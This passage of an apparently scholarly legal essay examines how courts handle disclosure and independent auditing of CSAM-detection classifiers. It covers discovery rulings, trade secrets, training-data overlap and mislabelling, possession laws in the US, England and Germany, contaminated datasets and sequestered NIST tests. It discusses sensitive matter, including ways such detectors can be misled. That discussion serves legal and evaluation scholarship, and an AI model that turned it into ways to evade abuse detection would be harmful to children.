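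Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. The prosecution supplied two, the matched photograph with its score and the list of other candidates. The other 11 included the program's name, version, and source code, its error rates and how they were measured, any edits to the still, details of the photograph database, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused to order their disclosure, partly because the prosecution intended to rely on the two witnesses rather than the software.

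In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the prosecution to produce the rest of the information. If the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses had been choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. The other candidates might have been suspects the police should have investigated. The court held that Arteaga needed the information to challenge the identifications and question the quality of the investigation, but it did not exclude the identifications.

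The prosecution argued that Arteaga should subpoena the New York police himself. The judges disagreed, because the New York police had run the search for the prosecution and had already supplied some of the material. They contrasted this with an earlier drink-driving case, where a private company maintained the breath testers and the prosecution's *Brady* duty did not extend to the company's repair records. The vendor of a CSAM detector looks more like that company than like the New York police.

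The 13 items the defence requested did not include the training data, although Arteaga's expert had called it critical for judging the software's reliability. The defence did ask about the database of photographs that the program searched for a match, but the program was not trained on that database. A lawyer who copies Arteaga's list and wants to know about the training data will have to add a request for it.

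In New Jersey, copying the list no longer guarantees disclosure of every item on it. Lawyers for Tybear Miles, charged with a murder in Jersey City, asked for the same 13 items, and the trial judge ordered all of them. The police had run an Instagram photograph through face recognition. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten possible matches, while another returned five pictures of him as its top five matches. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court that the order went too far. He had also written the Pickett decision as an appeals judge.

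Under the new ruling, the prosecution must identify the program, its version and its operator, and provide key measures of its performance. It must also disclose how the police used the program, including the photograph they submitted, any edited copies and the resulting matches. Fasciale expects this to be the minimum in most cases. For proprietary material such as source code, whoever wants to keep it secret must first show good cause, and then the defendant must show a particularized need. Miles's lawyer had said he did not know how helpful the code would be, and the court left him free to ask again once he knew more about the program.

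A vendor will probably call its training data proprietary, so a New Jersey defendant who wants it should expect to go through both steps. The best preparation is a statement, like the one from Arteaga's expert, that explains why the program's training matters for the picture at issue.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

Perlin objected to disclosure on commercial grounds. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a competitor could profit from his code. This objection may be stronger for training data, because a rival would have to read and adapt stolen code but could immediately start training its own detector on stolen images and labels. Collecting and labelling the images may also have cost the company more than writing the program.

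Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, answered this objection in a 2018 Stanford Law Review article, arguing that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She wrote that the privilege was a recent development in such cases, and that a 2015 California decision about TrueAllele was probably the first to uphold it. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking unfair advantage, and a defendant testing the evidence against him is not a competitor. A protective order can forbid his expert to share the material or use it outside the case. Companies already disclose secrets under such orders in civil lawsuits, sometimes to their rivals.

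*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), which Wexler co-wrote, applies her argument to validation studies and working copies of programs as well as source code. It also describes how a vendor can agree to disclosure and still make it nearly useless. In one case, Cybergenetics first offered the defence its code on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes.

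Wexler is persuasive about commercial secrets. New Jersey's Attorney General conceded in Pickett's case that disclosure would not prejudice the prosecution, which left only the terms of inspection in dispute. But a protective order does not fully protect the people in the training images. They have a privacy interest that the company cannot waive for them, and they suffer some harm even if the expert obeys the order. The law also limits who may copy CSAM. These are reasons to ask whether the defence needs the images themselves or only information about them.

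### How much to disclose

A judge can order several levels of disclosure between a refusal and a full copy of the images.

| What the opponent gets | Faults it could reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of sources and size | The illegal images all came from one source, or the innocent ones were all professional photographs | How many pictures resemble the disputed one |
| Make-up by relevant group | Few or no innocent pictures of children in the bath, or of people with dark skin | Whether the labels are right |
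| Labelling rules and labeller disagreement | Vague categories, or frequent disagreement about pictures like the disputed one | Mistakes that all the labellers shared |
| A list of file hashes | The same files in training and test data, or the disputed file in the training data | What the pictures show |
| The examples themselves | Particular wrong labels, or misleading details such as a watermark | How much any one picture affected the network |

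Even a one-page summary of where the training data came from can be useful to the opponent. The committee's papers describe a program that learned to recognise horses in photographs by relying on a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. A classifier could similarly learn to rely on file format if its developer took all the illegal images from a hotline that saved them in an unusual format, and all the innocent ones from the web. An expert who knew this could save an innocent picture in the hotline's format and see whether its score rose.

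A breakdown of the training data is most useful if it covers the groups relevant to the case. A company might report the age and skin colour of the people in its pictures but not how many were in swimming pools, because nobody asked for that number. The opponent should request a count of the training pictures with each feature that could have misled the detector in this case.

Labeller disagreement needs careful reading. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 pictures and agree on 900 of them. That sounds good, but suppose also that each of them called 100 pictures explicit and that they agreed on only 50 of those. Half of the pictures that one labeller called explicit were not explicit to the other. Statisticians use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

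kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Each labeller chose "explicit" 10 percent of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent of the pictures. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A company that reports only "90 percent agreement" leaves out how much of that agreement chance would produce. If the labellers could not agree on borderline pictures, a confident score from the detector on such a picture deserves some suspicion.

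A list of hashes lets an expert compare image collections without seeing the images, although she would need perceptual hashes to find altered copies. The list is sensitive, because someone trading illegal files could use it to learn which files investigators know about.

The training examples themselves can reveal the most, but going through them is slow. An expert who spent two seconds on each of 200,000 pictures would need almost 14 eight-hour days. She would probably examine a sample unless she had a reason to look for something specific.

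### Whether testing can replace disclosure

A proponent might argue that nobody needs the training data, because the opponent can test the finished detector. A detector may work well or fail however carefully its training data was collected. The training data can only suggest where the detector might go wrong, whereas a test shows how often it does.

Abebe and colleagues offer the best-developed proposal for testing by the defence. They first explain why the alternatives fall short. Reading source code may uncover programming mistakes but does not reveal an error rate. A validation study provides one, but the people who run it choose the test cases, which may not resemble the defendant's. A program that is correct on 99 percent of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other 1 percent would do very well in a validation study but give the wrong result for a defendant whose sample was in that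 1 percent.

Their procedure, which they call robust adversarial testing, has three steps:

1. The defence identifies the available cases with known answers, for example by combining the data from published validation studies.
2. It selects several groups of cases that share features with the defendant's.
3. It chooses a measure of performance and a pass mark.

Let *F* be the collection of groups. The tool *A* passes only if check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every group *Q* in *F*, so good results in one group cannot make up for bad results in another.

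In the paper's example, the defendant's sample contains about 100 to 200 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA from two people, one of whom contributed between two and four times as much as the other. The defence could test the program separately on two-person mixtures with that amount of DNA, on those analysed with the same manufacturer's equipment, and on those with a similar ratio between the contributors. The program must pass all three tests.

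The procedure would suit a CSAM detector well. If the disputed file is a bath-time photograph sent through a messaging app, the defence could test the detector on innocent bath pictures, compressed pictures, and compressed bath pictures. These tests would expose a detector that does well on average but badly on bath pictures, like the one in the earlier example, even if the company kept its training data secret.

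But the procedure may be too strict. Experts have listed more than 20 features that affect how well DNA programs perform. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and if a sound program had a 5 percent chance of failing the test for each pair through bad luck, it would fail nine or ten tests on average. Abebe and colleagues recognise that testing too many groups, or groups that are too narrow, could rule out all statistical software, and they leave open what happens when the prosecution objects to the defence's choices. They also count a group that is too small for a reliable estimate as a failure. Under the rule of three, even a detector that made no mistakes would need about 3,000 innocent bath pictures to show a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.

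Many defendants also cannot carry out the procedure, because it requires the vendor's permission to run the program, an expert with time to test it, and suitable test cases. The paper includes training data in the material that defendants need, so it does not present testing as a full substitute for disclosure.

### Faults that outside testing can miss

Testing works best when the test pictures are correctly labeled and neither they nor the disputed picture was in the detector's training data. An outsider often cannot check any of this without information about that data.

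The test pictures may overlap with the training data. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 10,000 innocent pictures without noticing that half of them were also in the training data. The detector flags none of the pictures it was trained on and wrongly flags 10 of the other 5,000. The developer reports a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, but the rate for new pictures is 0.2 percent. If the detector flags 90 percent of illegal files, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 450, half the 900 calculated from the reported rate.

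Test and training images overlap even in collections that thousands of researchers have used. In 2019 Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that 10 percent of the test pictures in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, had duplicates or near-duplicates in its training set. An independent tester can avoid the problem by taking new photographs, at least when the subject is legal to photograph. For illegal images, the tester may have to use the same few hotlines and police collections as the developer, and without hashes neither can tell how much the two sets overlap.

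A test can also fail to reveal wrong labels. Suppose the people who labelled the training data treated every picture of a child in the bath as sexual posing, and the detector learned to do the same. If those people also label the test pictures, the detector's mistakes count as correct answers and the reported error rate stays low. An outside tester who reuses those pictures and labels will repeat the mistake. One who relabels the pictures independently should discover it, but she would have to know beforehand that the old labels were a problem.

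Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Scattered errors like these usually do less harm than a misunderstanding shared by the labellers, from which the network can learn a consistent wrong rule. Reading the labelling instructions is the quickest way to find such a misunderstanding, and the instructions contain no illegal pictures.

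The hardest fault to detect from outside is that the disputed picture was in the training data. A large network can memorise individual pictures. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to a set of photographs and trained networks on them. The networks learned to reproduce every random label, but on new photographs they did no better than guessing. If a defendant's picture was in the training data with the label "explicit", a score of 0.98 may only reflect a labeller's earlier decision. No test on other pictures would reveal this, because the detector could still perform well on thousands of similar ones.

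A company could cause the problem unintentionally. Suppose it reports a user's picture, a reviewer confirms the detector's flag, and the company adds the picture to the training data for the detector's next version. If the prosecution later runs that version to confirm the original result, the detector will be scoring a picture it was trained on. The second score would look like support for the first but would add almost nothing to the reviewer's opinion. The prosecution should then call the reviewer, who, unlike the people who labelled other training images, judged the picture in question.

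A hash comparison would settle most of these questions quickly. The company could say whether the disputed file or a near copy was in the training data of the classifier version that produced the score, without revealing any other file. Because the request is so small, a judge should refuse it only for a good reason, and has grounds to distrust the score if the company will not answer.

Small disclosures of this kind could also make the particularized need test fairer. A defendant can't easily explain why he needs data he knows nothing about. If the judge first orders disclosure of a summary, the make-up of the data and the labelling rules, his expert can see whether anything in them bears on the disputed picture. She might find that the training data had no innocent bath pictures, and then ask to test the detector on some. Or she might find that labellers disagreed about a third of the pictures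 like the disputed one, which would be a specific reason to ask for an examination of those pictures.

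## Who may lawfully hold the material a detector learns from

A defence expert may have a good reason to examine a CSAM detector's training images and still have no lawful way to see them. In the United States, possessing even one such image is a federal crime, and there is no exception for research. Companies, police forces and hotlines hold the material under rules meant for reporting and prosecuting abuse, which hardly mention training or testing software. England and Germany have wider exceptions, but neither country designed them for auditors.

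### The US possession offence

Section 2252A of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2022) makes it a crime to knowingly possess material containing an image of "child pornography", the term federal law still uses. The maximum sentence is ten years, or twenty if the image shows a child who is under 12 or has not reached puberty. Since 2008 the offence has also covered knowingly accessing such material with intent to view it, so an expert cannot avoid the statute by viewing images on somebody else's server. Receiving or distributing the material carries at least five years in prison, and a researcher who sent a test set to a colleague would risk that charge.

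A person accused of possession has a defence if she had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. She must not have kept a copy or let anyone else see one. In 1998 Congress lowered the threshold for the offence from three images to one and added the defence in the same law, so the defence protects roughly the people whom the old threshold had left out.

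The defence suits someone who opens an unexpected email attachment, but it doesn't help an auditor, who has to keep thousands of images while she works. On a literal reading, even a researcher who finds two illegal pictures in a dataset could lose the defence by sending copies to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse, because NCMEC is a private nonprofit, not a law enforcement agency. A prosecution on those facts seems unlikely, but a university's lawyers might not want to rely on that.

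Section 2252A has one other defence, for images made with adults or without any actual child. None of its provisions mentions science, journalism or the preparation of a legal case. Mai and colleagues confirm that the United States also has no exemption for approved organisations that want to test AI systems. The main protection for an honest developer is the word "knowingly". She does not commit the offence if she does not know that her dataset contains an illegal picture, but she loses that protection when somebody tells her.

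### Companies, the clearinghouse and its contractors

Online companies are the largest private holders of CSAM in the United States because federal law makes them keep what they report. Under the rules reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers* (2026), a company must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once it actually knows of it, but has no duty to search for it. The report then counts as a request to preserve its contents for one year. In May 2024, the *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended that period from 90 days.

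Under the same Act, a company may keep the material for longer than a year "for the purpose of reducing the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation" or preventing such exploitation. Training a detector arguably serves both purposes. But another paragraph requires the company to limit its employees' access to what they need to comply with the preservation rules, and training a network is not preservation. The immunity provision has a similar gap because, according to Lexaris' *18 USC 2258B*, it protects companies from lawsuits and criminal charges that arise from their "reporting or preservation responsibilities". A company can therefore reasonably argue that it may lawfully train on images it has reported, but no provision clearly permits this.

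Companies must also permanently destroy the images if a law enforcement agency asks. A detector could then outlast part of its training data, and nobody could rebuild the detector or check the labels on the destroyed images.

The same statute limits who may receive the images. A company may share the images in its report only with law enforcement, with NCMEC, or as necessary to respond to legal process such as a subpoena, so it cannot voluntarily show them to a defence expert. The police may give a defendant information from a report if it relates to a charge pending against him, but most training images come from other people's cases. For those, his lawyer would need to show good cause and get a court order.

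NCMEC may share hashes of reported images with companies to help them stop abuse, but not the images themselves. It can, however, hire outside vendors to handle the images. The REPORT Act protects these vendors from most claims and charges unless they were negligent or worse. A vendor must encrypt the images, give as few employees as possible access to them, and have an independent auditor check its security every year. The audit covers only security, and nobody has to check whether software trained on the images is accurate.

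### Inspection instead of copies

Defence experts used to receive copies of seized hard drives under court orders. On July 26, 2006, for example, federal prosecutors in Virginia agreed to give a defendant named Knellinger a copy of his drive so that an expert could examine the images on it. The next day the president signed the Adam Walsh Act, and prosecutors withdrew the offer, according to the opinion quoted on the legal blog How Appealing.

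One provision of that Act, 18 U.S.C. 3509(m), requires CSAM in a criminal case to remain in the custody of the government or the court. A judge must refuse any defence request to copy it as long as the government makes it "reasonably available". The government does so by giving the defendant, his lawyer and any expert he may call at trial "ample opportunity" to examine the material at a government facility.

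Most disputes have been about what counts as ample opportunity. In a Kentucky case summarised in K&L Gates' *United States v. Hornback* (2010), the government offered the expert a private, unmonitored room as often as he needed it and let him telephone the defendant during the examination, but he had no internet connection. The judge considered this sufficient and also refused to order a copy of the drive with the photographs removed.

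George Jarman, a defendant in Louisiana, was more successful. His expert swore that time limits and other restrictions at the government facility had prevented her from running all her forensic processes. Prosecutors did not cross-examine her about this or call a witness to contradict her. In *United States v. Jarman* (2012), the Fifth Circuit upheld the trial judge's finding that she had not had ample opportunity to examine the material there. It added that an expert's inconvenience or a case's complexity would not have been enough. Knellinger also eventually got his copy, after experts testified that they could not practically do the work at a government site.

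The conditions in Hornback's case could be a serious obstacle to testing a classifier's result. An expert cannot run the disputed picture through a hosted detector from a room without internet access, and sending it to the vendor without permission might amount to distribution. Unless the vendor supplies a copy of the detector that runs offline, she can inspect the picture but cannot repeat the result. *Jarman* suggests that a lawyer could argue this with a sworn statement naming each test the expert could not run and explaining why it matters.

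Congress wrote section 3509(m) for seized evidence, and how it applies to training data is less clear. If a police laboratory trained the detector on images from earlier cases, they are already in government custody and an expert could inspect them there. If a company trained the detector, the government never held the images, so they cannot "remain" in its custody. A judge could order the company to deliver them to a government facility, but the company might reply that moving thousands of illegal pictures creates the risk Congress wanted to avoid.

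The provision also applies only to criminal proceedings, so a user who sues a company for wrongly reporting him has no statutory right to inspect anything, even though civil discovery is otherwise broader.

### The expert who made his own exhibits

Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, testified for defendants in CSAM cases in 2004. He wanted to show that viewers cannot tell real images from manipulated ones, so a defendant might not have known that his pictures showed real children. To make courtroom exhibits, he took photographs of two young girls from a stock photography website and altered them so that the girls appeared to be engaged in sexual acts.

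The FBI investigated him. To avoid prosecution, he signed an agreement admitting that he had broken federal law and promising to publish an apology. The girls' families also sued. U.S. Code section 2252A lets "any person aggrieved" by an offence claim damages, and a related section set a minimum of $150,000 for each child.

Boland argued that he had been helping courts. Ohio law exempts people who use such material for a proper judicial purpose, and a trial judge at first dismissed the families' claims. In *Doe v. Boland*, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states revived the lawsuit in 2011, because the federal statutes contain no exception for expert witnesses. In 2012 the court upheld an award of $300,000 to the two girls. Judge Sutton accepted that Boland had meant to help defendants and not to harm children, but held that his intentions were no defence. The girls could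 recover damages even though they had never seen the images.

Boland's best argument was that the Constitution guarantees defendants a fair chance to present a defence. The court answered that he could have made the same point by combining two innocent pictures into a third innocent one. That answer works for his demonstration, since jurors can learn how convincing digital editing is from a picture of anything, but it works less well for an expert who needs to measure a CSAM detector's error rate. Tests on altered holiday photographs would show whether the detector wrongly flags innocent pictures, but not how many illegal ones it misses.

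An expert who made test images today would also risk prosecution under a 2008 law against producing, with intent to distribute, CSAM that is a modified picture of an identifiable child. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The defence that no actual child was involved does not apply to such pictures. Wholly synthetic images are legally safer, but those that are obscene can still be criminal. The decision in Anderegg's case protects possession at home and would not obviously help a laboratory.

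### England and Wales

Two statutes in English law cover indecent photographs of children. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show one, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes simple possession an offence. The courts treat downloading or copying a picture as "making" one, so anyone who assembles a dataset of these pictures is likely to commit the more serious offence under the 1978 Act.

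A person charged with possession has a defence if he proves that he had a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be such a reason but told courts to be sceptical. It distinguished a genuine researcher who has no alternative to holding the material from someone who uses research as a pretence. A person charged with making a copy cannot use that defence and must instead prove, under section 1B of the 1978 Act, that making it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have separate exceptions.

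Section 1B is much more useful than anything in the American statute. A defence expert who copies images to test a detector for a trial is acting for criminal proceedings. A company that trains a detector can argue that it is preventing crime. An academic who wants to compare several detectors, with no case in progress, would find it harder to prove that making copies was necessary. All three would have to prove that the copying was necessary after being charged, because the section does not provide for advance approval.

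The police have the best access to this material. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of unique files from British police investigations. Border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. That check finds only known files, but in 2019 the Home Office also announced an algorithm to help officers sort images in the database by severity.

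Parliament has now created a way to approve some testing in advance, in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that protect authorised people who carry out "technology testing activities". The Act defines these as activities in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology for one of two purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or to help create it
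- testing whether anyone may be able to use it in that way

Both purposes concern image generators. A detector does not create pictures, so neither training one nor measuring its error rate fits the definition. The words "in connection with" could cover using a detector to sort the output of a generator under test, but only if the purpose was to learn about the generator rather than the detector.

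The list of offences the defence can cover would have been wide enough for auditors, since it includes making and possessing indecent photographs of real children. Ministers can change that list, which is in section 112, by regulation. Neither that section nor section 111 lets them change the definition of testing in the same way, so Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to include detectors.

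Nobody can use section 111 yet, either. The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), and the section came into force on June 29, but it only gives a power to make regulations. Mai and colleagues describe the defence as commenced but not yet operational. The regulations may attach conditions and fees to each authorisation and make it an offence to break the conditions. Such a scheme would suit detector audits well if Parliament extended it to cover them.

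### Germany

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code punishes possession of CSAM showing children under 14 with between three months and five years in prison. A separate section covers those aged 14 to 17. The offence does not apply to acts that serve exclusively to carry out one of the following lawfully:

1. the tasks of the state
2. tasks under an agreement with a competent public authority
3. official or professional duties

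The same exception covers giving the material to another person, so a prosecutor can pass images to an expert, who can examine them as part of her professional duties. The second item is the most promising for detectors, because a developer or university could sign an agreement with a police force or prosecutor's office before handling any images. The word "exclusively" limits this, so a company that also used the images to improve a commercial product for other customers might lose the exception.

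Only individuals can commit crimes under German law. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, explain that when a company is involved, the person legally responsible for it may be liable. Their paper is about image generators, but the rule also matters for datasets. They also note that conditional intent is enough for liability, which roughly means recognising that something may well be true and accepting it. A manager who suspected that a scraped dataset contained CSAM and kept it anyway could therefore face greater risk in Germany than under an American statute that requires knowledge.

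### Training on an isolated server

Developers can rarely hold the images, so the usual lawful method is to run the program where the images are kept, as Gutfeter and colleagues did in Poland with an isolated server. Only staff at the NASK-Dyżurnet hotline could view the illegal images, but the researchers could preview the lawful ones.

Under this arrangement, they could not check the images by eye for duplicates, so they used an early version of their network to turn each picture into a list of numbers and looked for pairs with very similar lists. They could not look for bias in the pictures either, so they counted the hotline's tags. About 45 percent of the people marked in the images were girls and only 3 percent were boys. They included both in every test set, but the detector was trained on few examples of abused boys, which could matter in a case about images of boys.

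It also affected what the researchers could publish. They printed examples of innocent pictures that the programs had wrongly flagged, but no examples of illegal pictures that the detector had missed. Their best network correctly classified 72.55 percent of the images of sexual activity. It presumably labelled some of the rest as sexual posing, which would still count as explicit, and missed others completely. Neither readers nor the researchers could see what the missed images had in common. The researchers also built programs that find people and body parts in an image, partly because those results are easier to interpret when nobody can look at the picture.

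Outsiders cannot check the hotline's labels, and some of those labels depend on national law. The Polish system treats erotic images of children as neutral if they fall short of sexual posing, because the hotline classes them as legal. English law prohibits "indecent" photographs, which Mai and colleagues say include erotic poses. A picture that the Polish detector correctly labels neutral under the hotline's standard might be illegal in England, and an English court would need to know that before relying on the detector's error rates.

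American developers use similar partnerships. Thorn has said that it trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's reporting system. In such a partnership, the institution that holds the images also decides who may test the detector. A defence expert can ask for the same access as the developer, but a hotline has no duty to grant it.

### Collections that nobody checked

Developers without a partner often train on adult pornography and other pictures from the web, assuming these are lawful. NudeNet, a free program that detects nudity, shows the risk of that assumption. Its dataset of more than 700,000 images had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share data.

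In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's reporting hotline, announced that it had found CSAM in the NudeNet dataset. The Centre counted more than 120 images of identified or known victims. Nearly 70 images focused on the genital or anal area of children who were or appeared to be prepubescent. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet. The Centre reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. Academic Torrents removed the dataset after the Centre contacted it.

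About 1 in 5,800 of the images showed known victims, so a careful developer who looked at 1,000 at random would have had only about a 16 percent chance of seeing one. Hash matching would have been a better check, because hotlines had already identified many of the victims, but hash lists go mainly to companies and police forces, not individual researchers.

So few images probably had little effect on what the classifier learned, and they give little reason to doubt its scores. Their legal effect is greater, because anyone who still has the dataset and has read the announcement can no longer easily claim not to know what it contains, and 120 images is far too many for the American defence to apply. A defence expert who wanted to examine NudeNet's training data could once have downloaded it in a few hours, but would now need the help of an institution that may lawfully hold it.

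According to the news site 404 Media, one app developer found this out by accident after uploading the NudeNet dataset to Google Drive while building a program to detect nudity. Google's systems flagged the files and the company suspended his accounts. He told child protection organisations about the dataset, which led to the Canadian investigation, and Google later restored his access.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported a similar discovery. He found more than 3,200 suspected CSAM entries in LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.8 billion captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, withdrew it and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 of the links removed. Anyone who had downloaded the images linked in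 the old list might still have illegal files.

### What the children in the pictures have at stake

The people in these images have strong reasons to want few copies and few viewers. None of them agreed to be in a training set, and most will never learn that they are. Congress states in findings printed with the U.S. Code that images showing a recognisable child can "haunt the minor for years to come". *Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned a woman whose uncle had abused her as a child and made pictures of the abuse. Therapy had helped her, but at 17 she learned that people were trading the images online, and her condition got worse. The Supreme Court accepted that each person who possesses such pictures adds to the harm.

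Each new collection also creates another opportunity for theft or leaks. A court can punish an expert who breaches a protective order by losing a hard drive, but nobody can recall the images once they have spread. Boland's case also shows that professionals with a respectable purpose can misjudge what they are allowed to do with pictures of other people's children.

The law is this strict even with victims. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3509*, they may inspect the material that shows them but may not copy it. Until the REPORT Act, a person who sent NCMEC a copy of her own childhood abuse images had no specific protection from a criminal charge. It would be hard to justify giving a software auditor more freedom with those images than the victim has.

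But victims also have an interest in detectors that work. A detector that misses most pictures of boys leaves those pictures in circulation, and independent testing is one way to find this fault. Survivor groups have campaigned for companies to scan for abuse images, which requires somebody to keep enough of them to build the tools. Strict limits are therefore easiest to justify when they prevent new copies from being made and more people from looking at the images. They are harder to justify when they stop an independent expert from running a program on images that a hotline or police force already holds, if she receives only totals, as the Polish researchers did.

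## Auditing a detector without copying its training data

Suppose a cloud storage company's detector scans an upload in March 2025 and the company logs the result as "CSAM, 0.97". Nobody opens the file. The company reports it, keeps a copy for the year the law requires, and then deletes it. By the time police seize the user's phone in summer 2026, he has deleted his own copy too. The prosecutor offers the log entry as proof that the user possessed an illegal picture. The user says it showed his three-year-old daughter in a paddling pool.

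His lawyer wants to know how often the detector gives innocent pool pictures such a high score, what data it was trained on, and whether that data included this picture or a near copy. An audit cannot show what the deleted picture contained, and it can answer the lawyer's questions only if the vendor still has the version of the detector that was running in March 2025. We assume here that it does.

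### Testing with lawful pictures

The defence can find out how often the detector wrongly flags innocent images without using illegal ones. With parents' permission, an expert could collect 2,000 photographs of small children in swimwear in paddling pools and run them through the detector. Suppose 40 of them, or 2 percent, score 0.97 or more. Even if every illegal picture scored that high, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 2 = 50, or about 70 after allowing for chance in the sample. That is an upper limit on the strength of the log entry as evidence, and the expert can calculate it without seeing any of the training data.

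The result is harder to interpret if none of the 2,000 pictures scores 0.97. Under the rule of three, the true rate of such scores could still be as high as 0.15 percent. If 90 percent of illegal pictures reach 0.97, the likelihood ratio is at least 600. If only 1 percent do, because the detector rarely gives such high scores, the same test supports a ratio of only about 7. The expert cannot find out which percentage is closer without running the detector on illegal pictures.

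This is ordinary software testing, so the method is mature. The defence has to trust the vendor to supply the version that scored the upload, and many vendors will not supply any version unless a judge orders them to.

### Stand-ins for illegal images

Researchers who cannot hold CSAM usually test detectors on proxy data, meaning lawful pictures that they hope will give similar results. In *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) tested the pornography detector in 4NSEEK, a European forensic tool. The tool combines the results of programs that examine file names, faces, ages and body parts, among other things, into a CSAM score from 0 to 9. They used 6,000 images, half of them pornographic, from a database of adult pornography, and reported a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.74.

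Despite the paper's title, neither figure measures how well the program recognises child abuse. They also do not show how often it flags innocent pictures. The recall equals the accuracy, which suggests that both are averages over the two categories.

Other researchers choose a proxy that copies the structure of the problem. Image generators can produce CSAM by combining two things they learned separately, children and sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Ana-Maria Cretu's team tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would prevent such a combination. They used glasses as a harmless substitute for sexual content and measured how easily a generator could produce a child wearing glasses. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann,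 2026) reports that the filters found about 94 percent of the pictures of children, and that a user then needed up to ten more attempts to get the combination. This is good evidence that such filters don't fully prevent the combination, but weaker evidence of how many attempts real CSAM would take. Cretu herself called for better proxies.

Mai and colleagues treat this as an open problem. In their example, a research team has built a tool to detect AI models specialised in producing CSAM, but has tested it only on proxies such as adult nudity. The good results might not carry over to the real material, for two reasons. A model's weights may represent that material differently from the proxy, and offenders may modify their models in ways that the proxy does not imitate. The team could then overstate its results or miss an important kind of failure. The first reason applies equally to a detector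 of pictures, because a network that recognises adult pornography may rely on adult bodies.

Face recognition is a rare case where lawful test images can be compared with real ones. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) reports results for programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The US standards agency NIST ran them on several collections, including roughly 10,000 images from child exploitation investigations. The table shows how often two of the programs failed to match photographs of the same person.

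| Test images | Wrong matches allowed | Missed by paravision-004 | Missed by vocord-007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.46% | 0.53% |
| Press-style photographs of adults | 1 in 10,000 | 2.88% | 2.80% |
| Child exploitation images | 1 in 100 | 24.67% | 84.68% |

The two programs perform almost equally well on lawful photographs. On the exploitation images, one missed a quarter of the true matches and the other missed most of them, even though NIST allowed far more wrong matches in that test, which should have reduced misses. A police force that chose between the programs based on their results with lawful photographs could easily have bought the wrong one.

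These are old face-matching programs, and children lying down with their faces half covered are hard for any of them. A better proxy, such as lawful pictures of children in awkward poses, might have separated the two. Mai and colleagues want researchers to work out when a proxy is reliable, and authorised organisations to repeat proxy tests on real material. Until somebody has done that for the detector in the paddling pool case, a detection rate measured on adult pornography should not go into a likelihood ratio.

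### A test on images that the developer never sees

The NIST figures came from a sequestered test, in which the tester keeps the images and the developer sends in the program. NIST (2015) invited companies and universities to join an evaluation called CHEXIA-FACE, which the Department of Homeland Security sponsored. Developers submitted compiled programs and kept their source code.

*CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes a NIST test that used images from devices investigators had seized. Some were harmless family photographs, but most showed abuse. Only NIST employees could run the programs on these images, and they did so on NIST machines. Developers first ran their programs on sample data at their own sites, and NIST checked that it got identical output. NIST also limited the number of submissions and would not test many settings of one program,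 because a developer could have used the results to tune it to the hidden images. Before the final phase, a developer could ask NIST to leave its name out of the public report, but its results would still appear.

Accounts of who held the images differ slightly. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* quotes a NIST spokeswoman as saying that the facial data stayed at the Department of Homeland Security and never went to NIST. This could fit the plan if NIST's staff and machines worked at a Homeland Security site. Either way, the programs ran where the images were held, and the developers received only results.

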